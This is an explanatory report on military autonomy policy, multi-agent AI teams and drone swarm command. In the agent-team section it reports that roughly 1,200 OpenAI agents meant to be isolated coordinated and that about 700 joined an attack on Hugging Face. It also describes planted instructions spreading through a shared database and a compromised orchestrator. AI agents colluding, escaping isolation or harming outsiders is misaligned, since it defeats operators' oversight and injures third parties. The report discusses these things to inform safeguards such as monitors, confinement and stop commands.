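The task force wanted to give operators more control, with better displays and training to support it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, was less confident that more control would be enough. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that the Army had automated the system without working out what its operators still needed to know, and had trained them more in drills than in judging unusual situations. He thought operators trained this way could not be expected to catch the system's rare mistakes.

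The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop and the crew that shot down the F/A-18 was on the loop, so neither arrangement prevented friendly fire. Both crews had the authority to hold fire, but almost everything they knew about their targets came from the software they were meant to check. The directive's rules on training, displays and realistic tests address many of these faults. But a Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably qualify for an exemption from senior review, so the officials best placed to demand changes might never examine it.

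### The revision that NSPM-11 ordered

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to its policy.

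The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It doesn't order the Pentagon to add or remove a human in the loop. Jack Shanahan, a retired general with long experience of such policies, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for an overhaul.

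Senator Ruben Gallego feared that a rushed update would weaken the reviews. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including attacks recommended by a decision-support system. He also pointed out that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's soldiers or civilians so that the ally would close its bases to US forces. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official and later co-wrote the study of automation bias described earlier, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the current text was written to adapt to new technology, and expected the military to insist on reliable weapons.

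Annual reviews could keep the directive from falling years behind the technology. They could also give the department a yearly chance to loosen it while it is in a hurry. The department wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command working by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Better wording will also achieve little if weapons programmes ignore it. A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's guidelines on responsible AI (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The directive requires weapons to comply with some of the same principles. By February 2026, the office that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight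 office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

### The Senate's draft rules

Congress could make parts of the policy harder to change by putting them into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a set of rules to its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes them. Autonomous weapons would have to:

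- allow human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or end an attack
- have a fail-safe that lets a person take manual control
- give operators enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets

The draft would also write the directive's senior review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but would not forbid using it to choose targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the rules set conditions for expansion.

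The supervision rule might go further than the directive, depending on how the Pentagon interpreted it. A strict reading would rule out a drone that goes on selecting targets after it loses its radio link, because nobody could supervise it or end its attack. Under a looser reading, a weapon would only have to allow supervision whenever the link works.

The incident repository is less ambitious but probably more useful. In 2003, the Tornado and F-16 incidents both happened more than a week before Patriot missiles killed Nathan White. A repository that quickly shared the details might have led other batteries to stop using automatic mode. It would also help the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to enforce the new standards despite a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

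The committee's draft rules are not yet law and will not bind the Pentagon until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the final bill. The House released its own version the same day, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

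### The dispute with Anthropic

A company can also try to set limits through its contracts. In early 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut the company out of defence work. As of September, officials expected to finish moving all their classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

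Anthropic challenged two designations in separate courts because the government had made them under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling, which does not settle whether a language model should select targets, still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

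Each side has a good argument. A commander can't plan an operation around software that its vendor may switch off, and voters can remove a government but not a company's board. NSPM-11 therefore orders agencies to make sure no vendor can disable or alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and the memorandum's language gives agencies a reason to avoid suppliers who warn them. A contract is also a weak way to control weapons in general, because it binds only one supplier and the Pentagon can buy from others.

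### Human judgment or human control

The United States prefers the standard of "appropriate human judgment", while many other governments and campaign groups want "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 brought the second phrase into international debate in 2013. Neither phrase has an agreed definition, but judgment can take place entirely before launch, while control suggests that a person understands what the weapon will attack and keeps some power over the attack.

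Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, shows how the standards can differ. It flies over an area, searches for the signals of enemy radars and dives on any it finds. Under the American standard, a commander who has good reason to think only military radars are operating in the area can launch it and do nothing more. Under a strict version of human control, the launch would be unacceptable because nobody approves the particular radar it hits. Many supporters of meaningful control would accept a looser version, quite close to the directive, in which the commander keeps control by limiting the type of target, the area and the time.

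American officials object that more control doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. Nobody can recall an ordinary artillery shell, and a tired operator may do worse than a homing missile. The crew that shot down the Tornado had full control over the launch and still killed two allies. Critics worry that "appropriate" can mean anything, including almost no human involvement when a commander is in a hurry. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons.

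The Patriot case suggests how to make either standard, judgment or control, more precise. A military could require that the person supervising the weapon have enough time, training and independent information to have a realistic chance of noticing a mistake. Testers could check this by planting false targets in exercises and failing any crew that fired at most of them.

### Britain, NATO, China and the United Nations

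Britain takes a position between the two. In its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement can come before launch, as it can under the directive, although the British wording sounds stricter. Britain has also opposed a new treaty.

NATO leaves decisions about weapons to its members, which disagree about a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, commits them to principles such as lawfulness, accountability and the ability to turn off a system that misbehaves. The principles give allied forces a common vocabulary, but they don't settle whether one ally's autonomous drones may operate over another ally's troops. That question is a practical one because a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado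 jet in 2003.

China officially supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but only on a very narrow class of them. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in their effects, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with a working off switch would fall outside this definition, so the ban would cover hardly anything that an army would want to buy and would leave China free to develop supervised and time-limited weapons. In 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

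States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, mainly in a group of experts attached to the treaty on conventional weapons. That group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN called for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The experts were still debating draft text and definitions in 2025, and Just Security judged in July 2026 that the main goals remained unmet. More than 150 states backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject in late 2025, but the United States and Russia voted against it. A treaty without the main military powers could discourage some exports but wouldn't bind the countries that build most of these weapons.

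### Who answers for a weapon's mistake

The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. NSPM-11 also holds commanders accountable at every level, but that passage concerns privacy, free speech and other civil liberties, and does not specify who is accountable for a mistaken attack.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, international criminal law can hold commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it depends on a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine can't form a criminal intention. Prosecutors would instead have to show that the commander's own conduct was criminal, for example because the commander launched the weapon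 knowing it couldn't distinguish soldiers from civilians.

An honest mistake is usually not a war crime, whether or not a machine is involved. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime. Autonomy makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, because more people contribute to a mistake and there is more that each of them couldn't have known. Suppose the drones in the example of the scattered tanks hit a farmer's tractor. The commander approved an attack on a tank formation, the operator launched on time, and the developer may have built software that passed its tests. Each could reasonably claim to have done the job properly.

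Under international law, the state is still responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and can owe compensation even if nobody is guilty of a crime. The state's responsibility does little to make an individual commander more careful. A military could do more by giving each person a specific duty in advance. The commander would be responsible for the limits on time, area and target. The officials who approved the weapon would be responsible for its known error rate, and the unit would be responsible for the crew's training. An investigator could then compare what each person did with that duty, as long as the weapon had kept the records that the Senate committee wants.

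## Teams of software agents

Responsibility for a weapon's mistake is hard to trace because many people each handle a small part of the decision. Companies create the same difficulty when they divide a job among software agents to finish sooner, to let each agent focus on less material, or to have one agent check another. The results depend on how the agents are connected and how reliably the work they pass to one another is checked.

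### Ways to arrange a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, classify teams by which agents can send messages to which others. *Independent* agents work without contact, and a program joins their answers at the end. In a *centralised* team, an agent called the orchestrator divides the job, reads the results and decides whether to ask for more. In a *decentralised* team, agents message one another as peers and try to agree over several rounds of debate. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also message one another. A hierarchy is a centralised team with lower-level orchestrators between the top one and the workers.

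Large teams can't rely on every agent communicating with every other, because ten agents form 45 pairs but 1,000 form 499,500. An orchestrator needs only one link to each worker, but it has to read everything they send back. If no orchestrator handles more than ten agents, 1,000 workers need 100 orchestrators above them, ten above those and one at the top. An instruction from the top then reaches a worker after three handoffs, and details can be lost at each one because the instruction is summarized.

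### What gets lost in a handoff

Suppose the finance manager in the earlier invoice example asks an orchestrator to check whether the box supplier has overcharged the company this year and prepare a claim. The manager adds that the letter should be friendly, because the two companies will negotiate a new contract in March. A records agent finds 12 invoices that are each $800 too high, though the delivery notes for three of them are missing. A letters agent then drafts the claim.

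| Handoff | Authority that should pass | Context that passes | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to orchestrator | To read this supplier's records and prepare a claim | The whole request | Anything the manager knows but didn't write down |
| Orchestrator to records agent | To read one year's invoices, orders and delivery notes | "Compare these documents" | The purpose of the comparison |
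| Records agent to orchestrator | None | "12 invoices, $9,600 too much" | The three missing delivery notes |
| Orchestrator to letters agent | To draft one letter | "Claim $9,600" | The March negotiation and the friendly tone |

The result is a curt demand for $9,600 when the evidence supports only $7,200. Each agent did roughly what it was asked, so testing them separately might reveal nothing wrong. Attaching the manager's original request to every handoff would have preserved the intended tone, but it would also have exposed the negotiation to every agent, including those that read outsiders' emails. A reasonable compromise is to let the orchestrator keep the full request and check the finished letter against it.

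The manager is still accountable for the letter, because delegating work doesn't transfer accountability. But if the letters agent must "ask its user" before sending anything, the draft might not reach the manager. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever first requests an agent's services, which can be another agent, and here it is the orchestrator. The company should therefore specify which approvals must come from a person.

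More is lost if the supplier also replies through an agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures between agents that serve different people or companies and hold private information. Sometimes an act that loyally serves one side is a failure for the other. For example, if the manufacturer's agent reveals that its company badly needs boxes by March, the supplier's agent would be doing its job by using that information. Neither company can inspect the other's agent, so each has to judge it by the messages it sends.

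### How errors build up

Suppose a job has 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of success. If failures are independent and any one of them spoils the job, the job succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99<sup>20</sup>). With 100 steps, it succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>). For a 100-step job to succeed 95% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 1,950 attempts.

Checking can prevent this by stopping an error before the next step builds on it. Suppose a checker examines every step, catches 90% of the errors, never rejects good work and has the agent redo anything it rejects. About one step in 1,000 then goes wrong unnoticed, and the 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. A perfect check at the end would also work, but the team would have to run the whole job 2.7 times on average to get one good result.

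Without a check, errors may go unnoticed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that faulty runs often finish without an error message. A wrong summary, for example, doesn't crash the program, because the next agent can read it like any other text.

Another remedy is to give the same step to several agents and take a majority vote, an approach that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) develops. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But agents built on one model often make the same mistakes, as AI reviewers do. If 4% of cases fool all of them and their other errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong about 5% of the time, and adding more voters cannot bring that below 4%.

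Shared errors have the opposite effect on a long chain. Suppose nine jobs in ten are easy and never go wrong, while every step of the tenth has a 10% chance of failing. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but about 90% of 100-step jobs succeed, instead of the 37% given by the familiar calculation. That calculation can therefore underestimate a team's average performance, but it also overestimates performance on the difficult jobs, which almost always fail however often the team repeats them.

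Letting agents discuss their answers can make those answers worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which teams had to settle on a probability. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These single cases show how such failures happen, but not how often. A team can guard against the first kind of failure by having each agent record its answer before it sees the others'.

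### What the experiments measured

Kim and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of single agents and teams. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, alone and in four kinds of team, for 260 combinations in all. Teams and single agents had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget. The newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

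| Task | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line computer work | 34% | 28% | 35% |

Compared with a single agent, teams did best in financial analysis, with a gain of 80.8%, and worst in planning, with a loss of 70%. A financial question can be divided, so one agent can read company filings while another reads news about regulation. Planning tasks, such as crafting a wall in Minecraft, can't be split this way. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and made the wall. The team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages. Teams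 of peers did slightly better than teams with an orchestrator on office tasks (66%) and web searches (35%). The software and command-line figures rest on 20 tasks per combination, so small differences there mean little.

The study is best known for reporting that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not how many more mistakes the teams make, and that is an odd measure for independent agents because they don't coordinate. When Kim and colleagues divided a team's failure rate by a single agent's, they got about 1.1 to 1.3. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once they allowed for other differences between the teams. The ranking supports having something check the worker agents' output,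 but a company shouldn't use the 17.2 figure in a risk calculation.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This rule fitted 94% of the cases in the software and command-line tests, but the statistical term that tests it most directly was no longer significant after they accounted for having only six sets of tasks. If the rule is right, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve, but better models will also make harder tasks feasible.

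In a smaller test on web searches, centralised teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than those with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. A company with a limited budget might therefore try using its best model for the workers.

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied how teams go wrong by reading records of their work, called traces. The version they released in April 2025 used more than 200 traces from seven popular software frameworks and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. The final dataset has 1,642 traces, which a language model labelled after the researchers had compared its labels with people's. They sort 14 kinds of failure into three classes:

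- system design, such as repeating a step or losing the history of the conversation
- misalignment between agents, such as restarting a conversation or misreading one another
- verification, such as accepting a result without checking it properly

The failure rates are out of date because the models were of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, but several of the 2026 studies still use the failure classes. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't remove these failures, because a badly structured organisation can fail even when its members are capable.

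Results with newer systems differ on how large a team should be. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had teams build web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a team of about eight. In larger teams, the work of coordinating outweighed the savings. This finding concerns token use, not the quality of the applications. Kim and colleagues, who tried up to nine agents, found that one of Google's older models did best in teams of seven. Yet in the same month as the web study, Anthropic reported a successful run with 1,000 agents.

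### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude agents rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents worked under one researcher for 11 days in August, producing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but according to Anthropic's technical report, the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

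The 13 million lines were too many for a supervisor to read, since even at one line per second they would take about 450 eight-hour days. The researcher didn't need to read them, because Lean rejected any step that didn't follow from earlier ones. An agent could make many mistakes a day without harming the result, and if two agents made the same mistake, Lean would reject both.

A checker doesn't organise the work, however. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, reports that early attempts failed because agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. The laboratory's platform, also called Prove2Me, solved this with a shared map of the theorem and all the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could look up which statements were ready to prove.

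In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) then tried the task without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. They told one lead agent to divide up the work and 999 helpers to expect assignments from it. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first run and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. If the lead had spent a minute on each helper, a single round would have taken nearly 17 hours, so the team also needed a way to coordinate without the lead. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

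This suggests that a better model can work with simpler organisation, which partly answers Cemri and colleagues. But the second team had a considerable head start, including a list of 59 milestones and 47 results already proved in the first run. Anthropic calls it a toy experiment. It used far more computing than the tests by Kim and colleagues, whose agents had about 4,800 tokens for each attempt, compared with roughly six billion for the first Fermat run. The experiment shows what a team can do when the budget is enormous and the job divides into thousands of pieces, not whether a team is the best use of a fixed budget, which is what Kim and colleagues asked.

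Even Lean needs some checking. In September the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which shows how a bug made Lean display a false proof as correct. The bug was outside the kernel, the core program that verifies proofs, and Lean's developers have fixed it. The bug doesn't cast doubt on Anthropic's proof, but a team of agents searching for any proof that Lean accepts might find a similar one by accident.

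A checker also tests only the statement it receives. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the first proof with the papers behind it. The final theorem was right, but some intermediate results were narrower than the published ones or used different definitions. Asher found no mathematical errors, but anyone reusing one of the 29,500 theorems should read its statement before relying on its name.

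### Which other jobs have a checker

Lean costs little to run, tests every step, and applies a standard that the agents can't change. Few company tasks have a checker this good, but some have one nearly as good. When agents move ten years of sales records into a new database, a program can compare every record and total with those in the old one. When they rewrite a slow program, another program can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Tests of new software cover only what somebody thought to specify. A program can check the arithmetic in the letter to the box supplier, but the only test of the letter's tone is how the supplier reacts.

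In military work, too, software can check some tasks but not others. A program can check that a day's air plan doesn't send one aircraft to two places at once, that each aircraft has enough fuel to return and that no two flight paths conflict. It can also test whether an exploit works against a copy of an enemy system, but it can't check whether a building in the target database is still a barracks. A plan that included the school at Minab could have passed every test of fuel, timing and airspace. Agents could therefore do much of the scheduling with light supervision, while people use separate evidence to establish what each target is.

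When a program can check only part of a job, an agent should work unsupervised only on that part. The records agent could search thousands of invoices unsupervised if a program rechecks each sum, but the claim itself would still go to the manager.

### How a team can go wrong as a team

Duplicated work is the mildest form of miscoordination. Worse, two agents may undo each other's changes all night, or each may proceed as if the other had checked the bank details. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so testing each agent separately can't replace testing the whole system.

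An error or an attacker's instruction can also spread. In a chain, it reaches one agent at a time, and any of them might stop it. In a team with a shared database, one planted note could mislead every agent that reads it, and a compromised orchestrator could mislead them all directly. Agents should therefore treat messages from teammates as information to check, as they would an email from outside. The database should record which agent wrote each note and what that agent had read, so that staff can find and remove everything that came from a bad source.

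Collusion is harder to detect because the agents help one another break the rules. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated in July, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. A monitor also has to compare what agents do, even when they have separate tasks, because each part of a joint plan may look harmless, like the five payments of $960 that together exceeded the invoice team's limit.

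Anthropic strongly confined the agents in its 1,000-agent run. Each agent had its own virtual machine with no internet access, connected only to a gateway that passed requests to the Claude model, the shared files and the database. An automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Martin and colleagues use several layers because they consider no single one sufficient. Confinement was unusually easy for this task because a mathematical proof requires no customers, suppliers or money. Agents that write to suppliers need at least one outside connection, which the company has to guard.

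### Controls for the whole group

The permissions and identities described earlier apply to each agent. A team also needs limits that an agent cannot escape by passing work to another. As in the invoice team, an agent may not delegate more authority than it has, and it should usually delegate less.

This rule would not have stopped the false refund in the revenue office example. The last agent paid it under its own authority, so no agent had delegated too much. Each request should therefore carry a record of who started it and what that person or agent was allowed to order. The paying agent's software can then refuse a payment that began with an order hidden in an outsider's document.

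Budgets have to be shared as well. If four agents check a common budget at the same moment, each sees $1,000 remaining, and each spends $900, the team spends $3,600. To prevent this, each agent has to reserve money before spending it, and the software has to process the reservations one at a time. Agents have to reserve computing resources in the same way. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

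Agents that can create other agents need a limit on their total number. If one agent creates three helpers and each helper does the same, there are 364 agents after five rounds. A sensible policy caps the number of agents and the number of generations, deducts each new agent's budget from its creator's, and sets an expiry date for each new agent.

Darapaneni and colleagues want every handoff logged so that mistakes can be traced. In the supplier example, the log would show that the records agent had information about the missing delivery notes but left it out of its summary. Even good logs don't always show where a failure began. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with software experience studied complete traces of failed runs. All three chose the same starting point in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. A company that wants to assign blame or fix the right agent should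 have more than one person review the logs.

Before a team goes live, testers should run it as a whole and deliberately introduce faults. They could put a wrong figure in the records agent's report and see whether it reaches the letter, plant a false instruction in the shared database, or shut down the orchestrator halfway through. They should repeat these tests when any agent gets a new model, because the other agents may have relied on how the old one behaved.

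Finally, one command has to stop every member, including helpers that other agents created. As with a single agent, the stop should cut off access instead of relying on a message. Closing a gateway like Anthropic's cuts every agent off from the model and from shared data at once. Programs that the agents have started could keep running, so staff also have to shut down the virtual machines, cancel scheduled jobs and withdraw the agents' access to outside services. The company should practise this with the full team running and measure how long the last agent takes to stop. If the team makes ten payments a minute and takes six minutes to stop, 60 more payments will go out after the order.

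## Drone swarms under human command

The commander of a drone swarm can reach it only by radio, and the enemy will try to break that link, so most of the limits on the swarm have to be built into the drones before takeoff. A company, by contrast, can stop its software agents by closing the gateway they all use.

### When many drones are a swarm

In a drone swarm, the drones coordinate during the mission, so if one crashes, others can take over its work without an operator reassigning it. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones in one operation, but President Volodymyr Zelensky said a matching number of operators took part, so this was a mass attack and not a swarm. A light show with a thousand drones isn't a swarm either if each one follows a path computed beforehand.

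Journalists and officials often call any large number of drones a swarm, which makes purchases easy to misread. According to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of its 2026 competition. Whether any of them fly as a swarm depends on their software and radios, and the army could instead assign one pilot to each drone.

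### How members share work and survive losses

The members of a swarm regularly send one another their positions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how vehicles in a swarm built by the defence company Northrop Grumman used these positions to avoid collisions. The vehicles formed a mesh network, in which every radio can pass on messages for the others, so a drone behind a building can stay connected through a nearby one. Inside large buildings, software stationed some robots as relays to carry data out.

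A swarm's work can be divided in two main ways. A central program can assign each task to the nearest suitable vehicle, or the vehicles can hold an auction. In an auction among 12 drones searching a wood divided into 12 squares, each drone bids its flying time to a square, and the lowest bid wins. If the winner later stops responding, the others auction its square again. Northrop Grumman's team tested an auction system in which a drone could accept a task without direct contact with the command post, as long as it could reach another drone.

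This kind of recovery has limits. If three of the 12 drones crash, each of the other nine has to search a third more ground. A drone that goes silent may also have crashed, or it may be working normally behind a hill. If it is still working, the others could lose a few minutes repeating its search or waste a weapon on a target it is already attacking.

Jamming drowns out radio signals with noise. It often cuts the long link to the commander while drones flying close together can still communicate. A drone that needs a pilot for every turn is then useless, so designers move decisions on board, beginning with navigation, then the pursuit of a target a person has chosen, and finally the choice of target. Each of these steps makes jamming less effective and leaves less for a person to decide. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. But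 each cable connects one drone to one pilot, and the cables of a swarm would soon tangle as the drones crossed paths.

### What a commander can set

Suppose the 12 drones are armed, and the commander wants them to look for rocket launchers in a wood four kilometres long and three wide. The commander first sets the goal, and "find launchers and report them" leaves the drones far less freedom than "find and destroy launchers". The search area has an outer boundary and may exclude places inside it. Northrop Grumman's operator drew no-go zones around trees that were missing from the map, and a commander could draw one around a village. A time limit of 40 minutes prevents the drones from acting on information that is hours old.

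The commander also sets the type and number of permitted targets, such as no more than three launchers. The limit on type is only as reliable as the drones' image recognition, which might mistake a loaded timber lorry for a launcher.

A commander can approve an attack before launch, when a drone finds a target, or just before it fires. The last option uses the most recent information, but it requires a working link when the drone is closest to the enemy's jammers. Recalling drones also requires a working link. An order to return should state whether it applies to one drone or all of them, and each drone should confirm it, so that the commander knows if only nine of 12 drones have turned back.

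The last setting is what the drones do when the link fails:

- **Return.** The army keeps the drones, but the enemy can end any mission by jamming it and may follow the drones to the launch site.
- **Hover or land.** Hovering drains the battery, and landing may give the enemy an armed drone.
- **Keep searching without attacking.** The drones can report what they found when they regain contact, though the launchers may have moved by then.
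- **Keep attacking.** Jamming no longer protects the target, but nobody can correct a mistake.

A short delay is useful in every case, because a drone that passes behind a building shouldn't abandon its mission after five seconds. For this wood, with a village at its edge, the third option is probably best. At sea, far from any civilian ships, a commander would have a better case for the fourth.

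### The OFFSET trials

The best public evidence on commanding large swarms comes from OFFSET, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2017. It aimed to let infantry units use swarms of 250 or more drones in cities, as Steinquest (2021) reported in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*. Two teams, led by Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, brought more than 300 vehicles to the final exercise in November 2021, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). The vehicles, small commercial drones and wheeled robots, searched a mock town for printed tags that stood for enemies, civilians, bombs and intelligence, and "attacked" by sending a Bluetooth signal.

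Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the Raytheon BBN team in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The team's two commanders usually took turns. Each wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The commander loaded a prewritten plan, started its phases one by one, and could also order extra "tactics", such as surveying a building. Software then picked nearby vehicles with the right cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who chooses a play and makes small adjustments to it.

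The researchers estimated workload every five seconds from signals such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3%, exceeded the overload threshold. The busiest period was a display for visitors, when the team wanted as many vehicles as possible in the air. The team planned to use 91 and deployed 74 in the first 35 minutes, when 16% of the estimates showed overload.

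These results support Adams and colleagues' answer of yes to the question in their title, but with several qualifications. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it for four years. On the main days with a single commander, the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. The simulated vehicles, unlike the real ones, always carried out their orders. The largest group of real vehicles, 140, had two commanders, who split the town between them.

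The workload estimates are also uncertain. The headset couldn't track eye movements, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. One commander considered visual workload the most important kind. The noise meter failed in every session, and stress seems to have pushed some estimates up. Because of these problems, the true share of overload could be higher or lower than 3%.

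Northrop Grumman's team reported that one operator with a laptop and a mouse had 174 vehicles in use at once. The operator started one mission by deploying every available vehicle, using nine tactics and 14 shapes drawn on a map. In a run with 100 vehicles, the swarm found 600 tags in about 20 minutes.

That operator had help from a commander who decided what the swarm should do, an engineer who watched the vehicles' condition, a field officer, a network engineer and eight or nine support staff. Counting all of them gives about 13 vehicles per person. Some of these people were there only because safety rules for an exercise required them, but an army would still need people to change batteries and repair drones. Errors in navigation and sensing kept the ground robots from entering buildings, so the team mainly did reconnaissance, the first phase of the mission.

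Neither team tested the most important decision in commanding an armed swarm, which is whether what the drones have found is enemy or civilian. The drones' cameras read tags that gave the answer, so no commander had to judge whether a blurred shape was a launcher or a lorry. Adams and colleagues expect that recognition errors in real use could increase the commander's workload.

### More vehicles, less knowledge of each

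Commanding drones as a group avoids the limit set by the usual fan-out formula, which estimates how many robots one person can control, because ordering ten drones to survey a building takes about as long as ordering two. But the commander then knows less about each drone. Looking at 100 drones for five seconds each would take more than eight minutes, and the OFFSET drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

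A display can instead summarise the swarm. The Raytheon BBN headset, for example, showed vehicles on the same task as one group. This works until particular vehicles have problems. The longest overload in the visitors' session lasted three and a half minutes and came while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries.

One commander felt "red lined" when the automatic selection of vehicles couldn't be trusted because it had been mixing real drones with simulated ones. Launching a real drone by mistake could have injured the safety staff, so the commander had to pick each vehicle by hand. On another occasion, the commander kept issuing orders even though the position data was at least half a minute late, and afterwards described this as "flying blind."

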